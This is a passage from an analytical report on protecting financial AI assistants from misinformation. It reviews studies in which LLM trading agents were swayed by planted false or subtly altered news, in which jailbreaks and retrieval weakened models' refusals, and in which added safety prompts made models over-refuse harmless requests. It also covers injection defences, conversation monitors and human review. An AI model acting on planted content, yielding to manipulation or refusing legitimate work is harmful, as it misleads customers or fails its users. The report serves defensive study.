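Several models working together did better, but only in some arrangements. In the first, a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, who reported to a trader, with a language model in each role. In the second, three analysts with different specialities reported to an aggregator, which summarised their views for the trader. In the third, three analysts debated for two rounds and the trader read the whole debate. The experimenters tested each arrangement on eight stocks, with one attack of each kind. They compared its decisions first with those of the single agent without false news, and then with its own:

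| Arrangement | Compared with the single agent | Compared with its own decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | – |
| Analyst, risk evaluator, trader | 28% | 31% |
| Three analysts and an aggregator | 9% | 10% |
| Debate | 74% | 84% |

Debate between the analysts gave almost no protection. According to Wang and Saxena, it turned one false report into an apparent consensus that the trader acted on. The aggregator, by contrast, weighed the report against the other analysts' views and passed on a cautious summary.

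The 9% is the best result of any defence in the study, but it may partly reflect general caution. Without an attack, the arrangement with an aggregator traded only one of the eight stocks, as did the single agent. The experimenters didn't test how it responded to a true report of a sudden event. An aggregator that discounted all dramatic news would have scored just as well, but would have been useless if an arrest had really happened.

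The false story also remained in the analysts' or the aggregator's text in every run, and only the trader's final decision stopped it. With an assistant that gives advice, the customer might read such a summary. Whether it misleads her then depends on how clearly it marks the story as unconfirmed.

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) comes closer to measuring this because it traces how false social media posts change the views of the analyst and coordinator models as well as the resulting trades. Consistently negative posts shifted those views considerably and worsened returns. Some arrangements of models dampened the effect, which agrees with Wang and Saxena's results.

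A more conservative trading policy also made the attacks less effective. Across five stocks, the attacks changed 70% of decisions under an aggressive policy and 28% under a conservative one. Every successful attack under the conservative policy was on one of the two stocks the agent had planned to buy.

### Small changes to genuine news

A changed number in a routine article is harder to notice than a false report of an arrest, which an editor could check with a phone call. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) tested hard-to-notice changes of this kind, which resemble the altered paragraphs in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*.

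The system takes a real news item and changes a figure, a date, a cause, the direction of a trend or the organisation concerned. It may then rewrite the item in a different style. It keeps only versions that stay close to the original and that a detector is unlikely to flag. After each round, it gives more weight to the kinds of change that have altered the agent's decisions before.

Liu and colleagues attacked an agent that traded Bitcoin and stored past news in a memory, retrieving items from it for each decision. They used prices and news from 60 days in March and April 2023 and added false news items every day. As in Wang and Saxena's test, an attack succeeded if the agent's decision differed from the one it made with clean news.

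The new system changed the agent's decision on 16 of the 60 days (26.67%). Three general-purpose methods for generating false text changed it on 9 to 13 days. With so few days, the new system's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 39%, and its lead over the best of the other methods could be chance. The days also aren't independent, because the agent remembers what it has read.

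The attack also altered the agent's system prompt to encourage a bias, such as overconfidence or fear of losses. Someone who could only plant articles would not have access to that prompt. Without this component, the attack changed 14 of 60 decisions (23.33%), which is the better estimate of the effect of corrupted sources on an assistant.

Even this rate required a lot of false news. In the full attack, 69% of the items the agent retrieved were false, and its decision still usually stayed the same. Wang and Saxena got much higher rates from a single item, probably in part because they invented dramatic events, though the agents and markets also differed. A much smaller share of forged documents would already be a serious problem for Tarnbay's assistant.

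Liu and colleagues also tested a defence that gave the agent a summary of recent prices and of what had followed similar periods in the past. The number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 11, but this difference of five days is again small enough to be due to chance. The share of false items among those retrieved also fell from 69% to 42%, so the agent may have done better partly because it read less false news.

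Price history can show whether a report fits the recent market, but not whether it is true. A check against prices would accept a false report that agreed with the trend and treat a true report of an unexpected event as suspicious. Prices would not help to check a claim about Quillmere's exit charge.

The agent's profits were a poor measure of harm. It gained 23.50% with clean news and 22.27% under the full attack, which Liu and colleagues treat as supporting evidence that the attack does damage. But under the three rival methods, it gained between 40% and 53%. In Wang and Saxena's two-month simulation, a sustained campaign of favourable false news left agents that started with $10,000 better off by $1,309 on average, mostly because of one stock. These agents made money because the false news happened to push them into a rising market.

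### Actions in simulated financial firms

Many financial agents do work more complicated than choosing to buy or sell. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) simulates 31 workflows based on real regulatory cases, including approving loans, reviewing insurance claims and checking payments abroad. Each workflow has permissions, compliance rules, a log, and a database that the agent can change.

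The researchers defined 107 ways in which an agent could break the rules, such as approving a fraudulent application or revealing a customer's data. For each one, a program checks the details the agent entered into its tools, the resulting changes to the database, and the conversation. This is a stricter test than having a judge model rate whether an answer sounds harmful, because an agent might write a careful paragraph about compliance and still approve the forbidden loan, which would show up in the database.

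FinVault's attacks reached the agents through users' requests, not false documents, so its success rates provide little evidence about the effects of corrupted sources. The benchmark is relevant here mostly for its method, which researchers could adapt by putting false information into the files that the agent consults.

Yang and colleagues attacked each of the 107 weaknesses with eight techniques, making 856 attempts on each of ten models. Success rates ranged from 50.0% against Qwen3-Max to 6.7% against Claude-Haiku-4.5, with GPT-4o at 37.6% and GPT-5-Mini at 27.1%. An attacker who could try all eight techniques would do much better, since at least one of them worked on 92 of the weaknesses in Qwen3-Max and 28 in Claude-Haiku-4.5. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 was the safest model by this measure, with 22, although individual attempts succeeded slightly more often against it (7.4%) than against Claude-Haiku-4.5.

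Some of the paper's more detailed conclusions don't fit its own data. Yang and colleagues say that gradual persuasion over several turns succeeded 64.5% of the time on Qwen3-Max, but their table gives 38.3%, which ties for the lowest rate of any technique on that model. They also rank insurance as the most vulnerable kind of business and credit as one of the safer ones, but this ranking is hard to trust because their list of scenarios puts insurance claim review under credit.

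The abstract presents the 50.0% as evidence that existing defences fail, but that figure comes from models with no added defences. The researchers tested three filters separately, and only on how well they recognised attacks:

| Filter | Attacks flagged | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.1% |

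Llama Guard 3 flagged legitimate requests more often than attacks. In Bloomberg's tests, the same filter, as supplied, had flagged only 0.2% of ordinary business questions. The two research groups used different questions and may have configured the filter differently.

These detection rates don't show how many attacks would have succeeded with a filter in place. If Llama Guard 4 caught successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often, it would have cut the attack success rate against Qwen3-Max from 50% to about 19%. The real reduction could be smaller, because a request that looks like normal business may get past both the filter and the agent. The filter would also have interrupted nearly a third of the legitimate work.

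### Retrieval and the model's own refusals

Retrieved documents can also affect how a model responds to requests it should refuse. In the Bloomberg study *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the model received five Wikipedia paragraphs per question and was told to answer only from those. The researchers used Llama Guard 2, a filter model, to judge the answers.

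Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and to 9.2% with it. Eight of the eleven models changed markedly, mostly for the worse. The documents themselves were usually harmless, since only 5.3% of the sets contained a harmful answer to the question. The table separates the two cases for six of the models:

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Documents with a harmful answer |
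|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Gemma-7B appeared to resist the effect because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the text, often because it failed to find them.

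An and colleagues read some of the unsafe answers that models gave when supplied with harmless documents. In some, the model had used the information for a different purpose. For example, one model wrote a misleading speech denying climate change, using an article on why people deny it and how to respond to them. In others, the model added harmful material from its own training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. Misinformation was one of the categories in which Llama-3-8B was safe without retrieval but vulnerable with it.

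The researchers suspect that when a request comes with relevant documents, a model treats it as a summarising task, to which its safety training doesn't carry over. Gehrmann (2025) gave a similar explanation in *Mitigating AI Content Risks in Finance*, a talk to a finance audience. He argued that models are trained on short questions but used with long texts, and that the additional context overwhelms their defences.

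A later experiment only partly supports this. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, September 2026) tested five small open models on the same 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated harmless documents. Every model gave the most unsafe answers when the documents included the answer. Unrelated documents produced the fewest, often because the model replied that it couldn't find the information. The length of the added text alone therefore doesn't explain the effect.

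With documents on the same topic, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B were about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi-4-14B was slightly less safe, and Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly less safe. Bloomberg's broad finding about harmless documents may therefore depend on the model. The Bloomberg experiment changed the instruction along with the documents, and the two studies used different models, questions and judges, so neither establishes how common the problem is.

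The choice of judge matters particularly for finance. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three filter models as judges. On questions about financial crime, WildGuard flagged 23.0% of the answers as unsafe and ShieldGemma flagged 0.8%.

An operator shouldn't rely on refusal tests that a developer ran without retrieval. Adding retrieval can also make some attacks fail. An and colleagues found that most jailbreaks tuned against Llama-3-8B without documents stopped working with retrieval, because the documents changed the prompt.

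### From trades to advice

Most assistants in the earlier examples give information and don't trade. For them, a false document does harm only if three things happen:

$$P(\text{misled}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{repeated} \mid \text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{believed} \mid \text{repeated})$$

A false document misleads a customer only if the assistant retrieves it and repeats its claim without an adequate warning, and the customer believes the claim. Wang and Saxena put the false item directly into the news, so retrieval was certain. Liu and colleagues measured how much of the retrieved news was false, not how likely the agent was to find any one planted item. Both groups counted changed trades, which may be more or less common than repeated falsehoods. None of these experiments involved a customer.

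A trade leaves a record that a program can compare with the record from another run. If the Quillmere customer sells because the assistant told her there was no exit charge, the broker's records show only an ordinary sale. She may discover the 3% charge months later, or never connect it with the assistant's answer. If a customer wrongly decides not to sell, there is no record of that decision.

Some experiments come closer to testing advice. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested planted documents on 100 financial-advice questions that a system had previously answered well, but the attack aimed to make the answers uninformative, not false. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) offers a better design for finance, although its questions are about health. The researchers used questions with known correct answers, documents that people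 had labelled as helpful or harmful, and deliberately falsified versions of the helpful ones. They also varied what the user already seemed to believe. A financial version could check the charges an assistant gives against fund factsheets and count the errors. It could also test whether a customer who asks "Hasn't Quillmere dropped its exit charge?" gets a worse answer than one who asks what the charge is.

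Wang and Saxena's agents traded at historical prices, which their orders couldn't move. The false news led each agent to commit about $16,000 of the $20,000 it could spend, but the experiment can't show whether thousands of such agents would cause another fall like that of 2013. This limitation matters less for advice, because a false statement about a fund's charge is wrong whatever the market does.

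The effect of the missing human check is harder to assess. The trading agents acted without anyone's approval, whereas a customer reads the assistant's answer before acting on it. She might notice an absurd claim about explosions or arrests, but she is unlikely to notice a wrong exit charge when she had to ask what the charge was. A human adviser at Tarnbay who knew the fund would be a much better check.

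Ordinary source checks would probably catch many of the false items. Wang and Saxena assumed that the attacker had only a public account and that nobody checked the feed for accuracy. An assistant that used only company filings and established news services would not normally receive a post from such a feed. Liu and colleagues put altered articles directly into the agent's news store, and comparing these with the publishers' originals would have revealed the changes.

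The AP message would have passed a simple check of this kind because it came from the agency's real account. A second, independent source would have exposed it. Counting sources isn't enough, since invented agreement between several sources changed 61.6% of decisions in Wang and Saxena's main test. They recommend independent feeds, announcements that a company has formally confirmed, and limits on how much one unverified item can change a portfolio, but didn't test any of these.

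A trader who waits for confirmation can lose money, because the price may move in the meantime. The Quillmere customer doesn't need her money until next year, so waiting does her almost no harm. Tarnbay's assistant can therefore tell her if a document conflicts with the fund manager's current factsheet, and pass the question to a member of staff.

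## Experiments with defences beyond content filters

Source checks protect honest customers but do little to stop a user who wants a false answer. The easiest defence against such a user is to add a few sentences to the system prompt.

### Added safety instructions

Hou and colleagues tried three kinds of added instruction on the Chinese half of their benchmark: a general reminder to answer responsibly, examples of refusals, and a set of safety rules for finance that they wrote themselves. On Qwen2.5-32B, the general reminder cut the success rate of one rewording attack from 68.2% to 29.3%. The financial rules cut the success rate of repeated rewriting from 81.7% to 47.7% on the same model, but only from 90.1% to 72.2% on GLM-4-9B. None of the three instructions mitigated the character-level disguise.

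Hou and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5 did better because it follows instructions more closely. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report results that only partly fit this explanation. They put a written safety policy in the prompts of three models and tested them on Fortress, a general collection of jailbreaks. The success rate of the jailbreaks fell from 61.0% to 43.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 46.4% to 16.6% on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, but it also fell from 32.4% to 9.4% on Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the three. The Llama model had become more cautious overall, and on a separate set of harmless requests that look unsafe, it fully answered 68.8%, down from 92.0%.

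Hou and colleagues' benchmark contains only harmful requests, so their trials couldn't show whether the defence also makes models answer fewer harmless ones. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, though from outside finance. It tested Llama-3.1-8B with an added general reminder against seven kinds of conversational attack. The reminder cut average attack success from 74.9% to 44.0%, but the share of harmless requests that the model fully answered also fell, from 93.0% to 61.1%. *Learning to Conceal Risk* (Cheng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that added safety instructions gave GPT-4o little protection against attacks that adapt during a financial conversation.

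### Safety training on financial cases

Training can put the same rules into the model's parameters, so that they no longer depend on a passage in the prompt. A common obstacle is that regulators publish rules, while training needs examples of good answers. Wu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, start from the written policy instead. A powerful model reads the policy and writes requests that would break it. The model under training then answers each request twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without. Each request *x* gets a score:

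$$s(x) = \bar{\ell}(y_{\text{without}} \mid x) - \bar{\ell}(y_{\text{with}} \mid x)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to an answer when it can't see the policy. Suppose the tokens of its ordinary answer have a typical probability of 0.6, and those of the policy-guided answer 0.2. The score is then ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. A high score means the policy would greatly change the model's behaviour. Training uses only the highest-scoring requests.

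The model next writes fresh answers without the policy. Training moves the model's probabilities at every token towards those of a copy that has the policy. In principle this should help with shallow refusal, because the correction also applies partway through an answer that has started badly.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with two sets of harmful financial requests. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful). The average fell from 4.29 to 2.21 on one set and from 1.93 to 1.13 on the other. Risk is hard to judge from these averages because they don't show how many answers were fully harmful. If every answer scored either 1 or 5, an average of 2.21 would mean that 30% were still fully harmful, down from 82%, but if most answers scored 2, almost none might have been.

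Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of safe answers made the model less useful. The share of harmless financial requests that it fully answered fell from 99.9% to 85.6%, and its accuracy on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, fell from 42.0% to 35.3% (from 63 to 53 correct answers out of 150). With Wu and colleagues' own method, the figures were 99.3% and 42.0%. Even at 42.0%, the model got most of these ordinary questions about filings wrong, and this kind of training did not improve its accuracy.

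All of these tests used single requests, so they don't show whether the training works over a whole conversation. Financial knowledge doesn't seem to be a substitute for this training. *TRIDENT* (2025), a benchmark for finance, medicine and law, reports that specialised models often behaved unsafely, while models with safety training were much less harmful. Later fine-tuning can undo this training, as it can any other safety training, and *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) warns that testing the model on its normal tasks won't reveal the loss.

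### Monitoring whole conversations

TRACE trains a model to assess the whole conversation before each reply. The model first lists signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation. It then gives an innocent and a hostile explanation of what the user wants, and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation a risk score. It answers normally at 1 or 2, gives a limited answer at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

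Having to argue both sides is meant to stop the model from settling on a refusal as soon as a sensitive word appears. Miah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 harmless ones and 600 harmless ones about sensitive topics. They then tested it on 120 harmful goals from general collections:

| Defence | Average attack success | Harmless requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|
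| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| General reminder | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted to conversations | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| STAIR, trained to reason about safety | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

Giving an ordinary content filter the whole conversation helped much less than training the model to assess the conversation. TRACE also worked fairly well against two attacks not included in its training, which succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time. The same training cut the average attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%.

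The model flagged signs of manipulation in 4% of the first turns of attacks and 85% of the seventh turns. The defence therefore has few flags to act on early in an attack, and a user who needs only one misleading paragraph may get it before the manipulation becomes apparent.

Financial conversations would probably be harder for TRACE. It treats claims of authority and academic purpose as possible signs of manipulation, but many honest users of a broker's internal assistant are professionals who mention their work. The 93.3% comes from single requests on general topics, so it doesn't measure how often TRACE would obstruct a long discussion with a compliance officer. The assessment also adds about 250 tokens to each harmless turn, so the customer waits longer and the operator pays more.

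Operators can also monitor conversations without retraining the model. *THRD* (2026) combines scores for the latest message and the conversation so far with a check on whether the answer would help someone do harm. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a separate detector that blocks conversations scoring above a single threshold. The paper leaves reducing false positives and improving thresholds for different subjects to future work, so a bank would have to find its own threshold by testing.

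None of this would catch the accidental omissions in the summary for the Quillmere customer's brother, because her messages show no intent to mislead.

### Approved sources and calculations in code

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that checks an answer against company filings. It splits the answer into single claims and finds the passage or table cell relevant to each one. A smaller model then labels the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. For a derived figure such as a profit margin, the system identifies the formula from a library of 47, finds the inputs in the filing and repeats the calculation. It rewrites any claim that fails and adds a citation.

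On FinQA, a collection of questions about companies' earnings reports, the results were:

| System | Unsupported claims | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o with FinGround's retrieval | 11.3% | 75.8% |
| FinGround | 3.6% | 75.1% |
| FinGround, removing claims instead of rewriting them | 3.6% | 70.2% |

FinGround made far fewer unsupported claims than GPT-4o but was barely more accurate, and the second row suggests that the whole gain in accuracy came from better retrieval. An answer can match a filing perfectly and still give the figure for the wrong year, so checking claims protects customers more from invented claims than from misunderstandings. Removing doubtful claims lowers accuracy by about five points because some of the removed text was needed to answer the question.

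Small errors are the hardest to find. The detector caught about 90% of errors overall, but only 71.4% when the wrong figure was within 5% of the true one. If Tarnbay's assistant gave Quillmere's charge as 0.83% instead of 0.85%, the error would fall in this range. Many of the false alarms came from words such as "roughly", which a careful assistant ought to use when a figure is uncertain.

FinGround also relies on its sources being genuine. When two documents conflict, it uses the one with the later filing date and flags the conflict. This is sensible for restated company accounts, but it would favour a forged notice dated today over last month's factsheet. Tarnbay would first have to decide which sources to allow, for example only documents that come directly from the fund manager.

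Even with the right figures, a model may miscalculate. *CIFQA* (Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena, 2026) uses ordinary program code for the calculations. Language models interpret the question, extract the amounts and dates, and plan the calculation. The code then looks up the rate, counts the days and computes the result. The test had 101 calculation questions about fixed-term deposits, and an answer counted as correct only if it was within one Indian rupee of the right amount. The system, using Llama-Scout-17B, got 95.5% right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 83.7%, Gemini 3 got 70.3% and GPT-5.3 got 45.0%, although all three had the formulas and rate tables.

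On early withdrawals, the questions most like the Quillmere customer's, the system got 92.9% right, compared with 78.6% for Claude and 25.0% for GPT-5.3. The tolerance was so strict that some of the failures may be rounding differences that would mislead nobody. The test was also small, and the people who designed it also built the system.

Parekh and colleagues conclude that a system's design matters more than the size of its model, but their own results qualify this. When they replaced Llama-Scout-17B with the smaller Llama-8B and kept the same code, accuracy fell to 68.8%, below both Claude and Gemini. Code can't correct a wrong date or amount that a weak model has extracted from the question. On policy questions, which involve little calculation, the full system scored 72%, while the three commercial models scored between 88% and 100%.

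In the Tarnbay example, if the customer invests $10,000 and sells after a year, the code can calculate and report the 3% exit charge of $300. The model still has to identify the charge as relevant because she plans to sell next year.

### Separating instructions from retrieved data

A genuine-looking document may contain instructions as well as facts. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) lists several common defences against such instructions. An operator can put markers around retrieved text so that the model treats it as data, or repeat the user's request after that text. The operator can also run a detector that rejects suspicious text, or have a model select the tools needed for the task in advance so that an injected instruction can't trigger any others.

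*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports how some of these defences affect an agent's ability to complete the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a test that hides instructions in the data an agent reads. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 78% of the tasks with no defence, 82% with markers, 81% when the request was repeated and only 34% with the detector. A detector that rejects a suspicious bill also stops the agent from paying it. Markers did not reduce task completion, but these figures do not show how well they block attacks.

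Newer models may depend less on added defences. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on 20 combinations of a banking task and a hidden instruction, and the attack never succeeded, even without an added defence. But the test covered only one kind of attack, and with 20 attempts the true success rate could still be around 15%.

Full separation remains unsolved. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes layers of trust, in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank anything in a document. But a model can apply this ranking only if it can identify which sentences are instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that attackers can get even models trained on the markers to follow planted instructions. A false report that Quillmere has dropped its exit charge contains no instruction, so even perfect separation would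 let it through.

### Approved answers

The strictest design doesn't let the model write its own answers. Tarnbay's compliance staff could write a few hundred answers, and the model would only choose among them and fill in current figures from a database. If no answer fitted, it would pass the customer to an employee. A salesman couldn't get an upbeat advertisement from such an assistant, however he phrased the request, because the prewritten answers wouldn't include one.

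There seem to be no published trials of financial assistants limited in this way. The nearest evidence comes from *aiAuthZ*, which allowed an agent to send money only to payees on an approved list. With no attack under way, the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% on both models, because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The restriction would help only if an attack deceived the model, and neither model was deceived in this test, so it only reduced task completion.

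An answer library would have a similar weakness with new questions. It might cover Quillmere's charges but not how they affect somebody who must sell in a year. The model could also choose an answer that is correct but addresses a different question, and the library would need updating whenever a charge changed. Its advantage is that a person can check every answer before any customer sees it, whereas free text would require somebody to approve each reply.

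### Human approval

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three ways for people to oversee a system. A person can approve every decision, watch and step in for exceptions, or set the aims and review overall results. At three minutes each, approving all of Tarnbay's 100,000 conversations would take 5,000 hours. Reviewing only those its filter flagged would take about 105 hours.

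More checking isn't necessarily better, because people tend to trust automated suggestions too much, a tendency known as automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 experiment in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

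*Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests that reviewers check the figures in a client's brief less often when they believe errors are rare. In the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewers knew this, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When they had been told that only 3% of drafts were wrong, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 9 of the 12 wrong drafts got through, which is 22.5% of all the briefs. The reviewers appear to have been language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people.

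Skipping the checks saved 21 minutes per draft. Each error counted as a loss of 600 minutes in the experiment, so the expected loss was 0.225 × 600, or 135 minutes per draft. Every reviewer who looked up a line that exposed the error corrected it. Reviewers missed errors because they didn't look up those lines, which suggests that Tarnbay should tell reviewers the true error rates and require them to open the factsheet before they approve a figure.

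There is little evidence from finance. In a four-week pilot of FinGround, 24 analysts used the system for 1,847 queries. They overruled it at a steady rate of about 6%, with no sign that their attention declined. They also reported 27 errors that the system had missed, but they may have missed others themselves. The pilot had no comparison group, and Guo and colleagues present it as a guide to design rather than a precise measurement.

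Outside finance, *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) makes the stronger claim that human approval makes AI-assisted social science reliable. Blinded experts judged the outputs of 280 runs, but the study also counted a run as a success if the human supervisor stopped it because of a design flaw. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad work from being published, but a supervisor who stopped every run for a supposed flaw would get a perfect score. A customer assistant also has to answer questions, so a trial in finance should report how many good answers the reviewers held back.

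### Combining layers

The defences protect against different routes to a misleading answer:

| Defence | User wants misinformation | Third party corrupts a source | Assistant makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions and training | Main purpose | Little effect on false reports | Little effect |
| Conversation monitoring | Catches gradual requests | Little effect | Little effect |
| Approved sources and claim checks | Catch unsupported claims | Keep out unapproved documents | Main purpose |
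| Calculations in code | Little effect | Correct sums from false inputs | Prevent arithmetic errors |
| Separation of instructions and data | Little effect | Stops some injected instructions | Little effect |
| Approved answers | Leave no free text to misuse | Help if the figures are protected | Wrong or outdated choices remain |
| Human approval | Helps if the intended use is clear | Helps if the reviewer checks the source | Helps if the reviewer checks the figures |

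An operator may have seven defences and still face a forged notice with only two or three that matter. Even those may fail together. Suppose an attack has to pass three layers, and each layer misses 30% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share that gets through all three is

$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 2.7\%$$

If all three layers miss the same attacks, 30% of attacks get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. Most real systems probably fall between this case and one where misses are fully independent. For example, if every layer misses the same 10% of attacks and the remaining misses are independent, about 11% get through, which is four times the share if all misses were independent.

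In Hou and colleagues' trials, all three added instructions failed against the same character-level disguise, so an operator who used all three together would probably still be exposed to it. Models that rely on the same false report can also fail together, as they did when Wang and Saxena's analysts debated. Layers of defence are more likely to fail independently if they use different information, as do a model trained to refuse, a program that compares charges with the factsheet and a limit on new accounts.

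Adding layers also blocks more legitimate requests than a single layer would. If three layers each wrongly block 2% of legitimate requests, and their errors are independent, together they block 5.9%.

Repeated attempts also weaken a defence. If an attack has a 5% chance of success each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

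Miah and colleagues' data suggest that the formula can be a fair guide, even though real attempts may not be independent. They also tested TRACE with repeated single-message attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B with TRACE, 11.7% of the harmful goals succeeded within three attempts, or about 4% per attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts 34% within ten attempts, and the measured figure was 38.3%. Without TRACE, the formula predicts 98% within ten attempts. The measured figure was lower, at 90.8%, probably because a few goals were much harder than the rest.

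Limiting attempts can therefore work better than improving the model. Halving the 5% chance of success per attempt would lower the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts from 64% to 40%, while stopping the user after five attempts would lower it to 23%. The limit has to apply to the account because a user can start a new conversation at any time. A determined user may also open several accounts, but a broker that verifies its customers' identities can link them more easily than the operator of a public chatbot can. Honest customers also rephrase questions, so the limit should count only suspicious attempts.

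### Legitimate compliance and research work

A common objection is that defences strict enough to stop fraudsters make an assistant useless to people who fight fraud. A compliance trainer needs examples of misleading advertisements, and a researcher may need fifty of them. Some evidence supports this objection. With a general reminder, Llama-3.1-8B fully answered only 61.1% of harmless requests, and the figure for STAIR was 53.1%. Ordinary safety fine-tuning made a model stop fully answering about one in seven harmless financial requests.

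But these drawbacks aren't inevitable. Attacks succeeded far less often with TRACE than with the reminder, and the model still answered at least as many harmless requests as the original. Wu and colleagues' training lowered performance on harmless financial requests by less than one percentage point. Checking figures against a factsheet or doing sums in code doesn't require the assistant to refuse anything, and both help researchers as much as customers.

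But these results don't fully resolve the trainer's case. The harmless requests in such tests are ones a model should be able to recognise as harmless, whereas the trainer may ask for a misleading advertisement in the same words as the salesman.

Tarnbay could instead give its trainers a separate assistant behind a staff login. This assistant would refuse less, record every request and be unable to send anything to customers. The customer assistant could then stay strict with little inconvenience, since few customers need examples of fraud. This wouldn't stop a dishonest trainer from copying the text by hand, although the record would help to identify them. It also wouldn't stop prompt injection, because a planted instruction runs with the permissions of whoever opened the document.

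No financial firm seems to have published a comparison of separate assistants with a single shared one. Tarnbay could run a small comparison by giving a month of its trainers' real requests to both assistants and counting how many each refused.

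## Evidence from deployed assistants, users and supervisors

Models give customers wrong financial answers even without an attack. The harm an attack adds depends on how common these mistakes are and how many people act on an assistant's answers.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Saturn, a British firm that sells AI software to financial advisers, tested 18 models in July 2026 for *Artificial Authority* (2026). An experienced paraplanner (someone who researches and drafts recommendations for advisers) asked each model 121 questions about British personal finance, five times each. According to Mint, an answer passed only if it contained every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential. Excluding one model that its developer had retired, 43% of answers passed and the rest were wrong or incomplete.

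*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that paid models failed 49% of the time and free models 63%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, failed 39% of the time, and the worst free model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed 82%. The average failure rate was 46% on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 88% on hard questions, which had several parts and interacting tax rules. *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (Professional Adviser, 2026) puts the failure rate on hard questions at 99% for some models.

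The marking rule explains part of this. Suppose a complete answer needs eight points, and a model gets each one right with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all eight is

$$0.9^8 \approx 43\%$$

With 20 points, the chance falls to 12%. The figures for eight and 20 points happen to match Saturn's pass rates for all questions and for hard ones, although its questions may not have had those numbers of points. A model could therefore fail most hard questions while getting nine tenths of the required content right. Such an answer still wouldn't help the Quillmere customer if it left out the 3% exit charge.

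Randall also lists the commonest reasons for failure. If each failed answer has only one reason, they translate into shares of all answers as follows:

| Result | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | – | 43% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Used out-of-date rules | 2.3% | 1.3% |
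| Other reasons | 36.1% | 21% |

More than half of the failures were omissions. Invented and outdated rules affected about 5% of all answers. Even if every failure in the last row was a false statement, about 25% of answers would be false. That is still a lot, but well below the "wrong 57% of the time" that several headlines reported.

Some of the false answers could have been expensive. One model told a student that her loan repayments would stop if she left the United Kingdom for good, but leaving can raise them. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) describes pension advice from Claude Haiku 4.5 that could have led to a tax charge of £17,500. Omissions can be just as harmful. One free model advised paying off the debts with the highest interest first, without mentioning that unpaid rent or council tax can have more serious consequences than a credit card balance.

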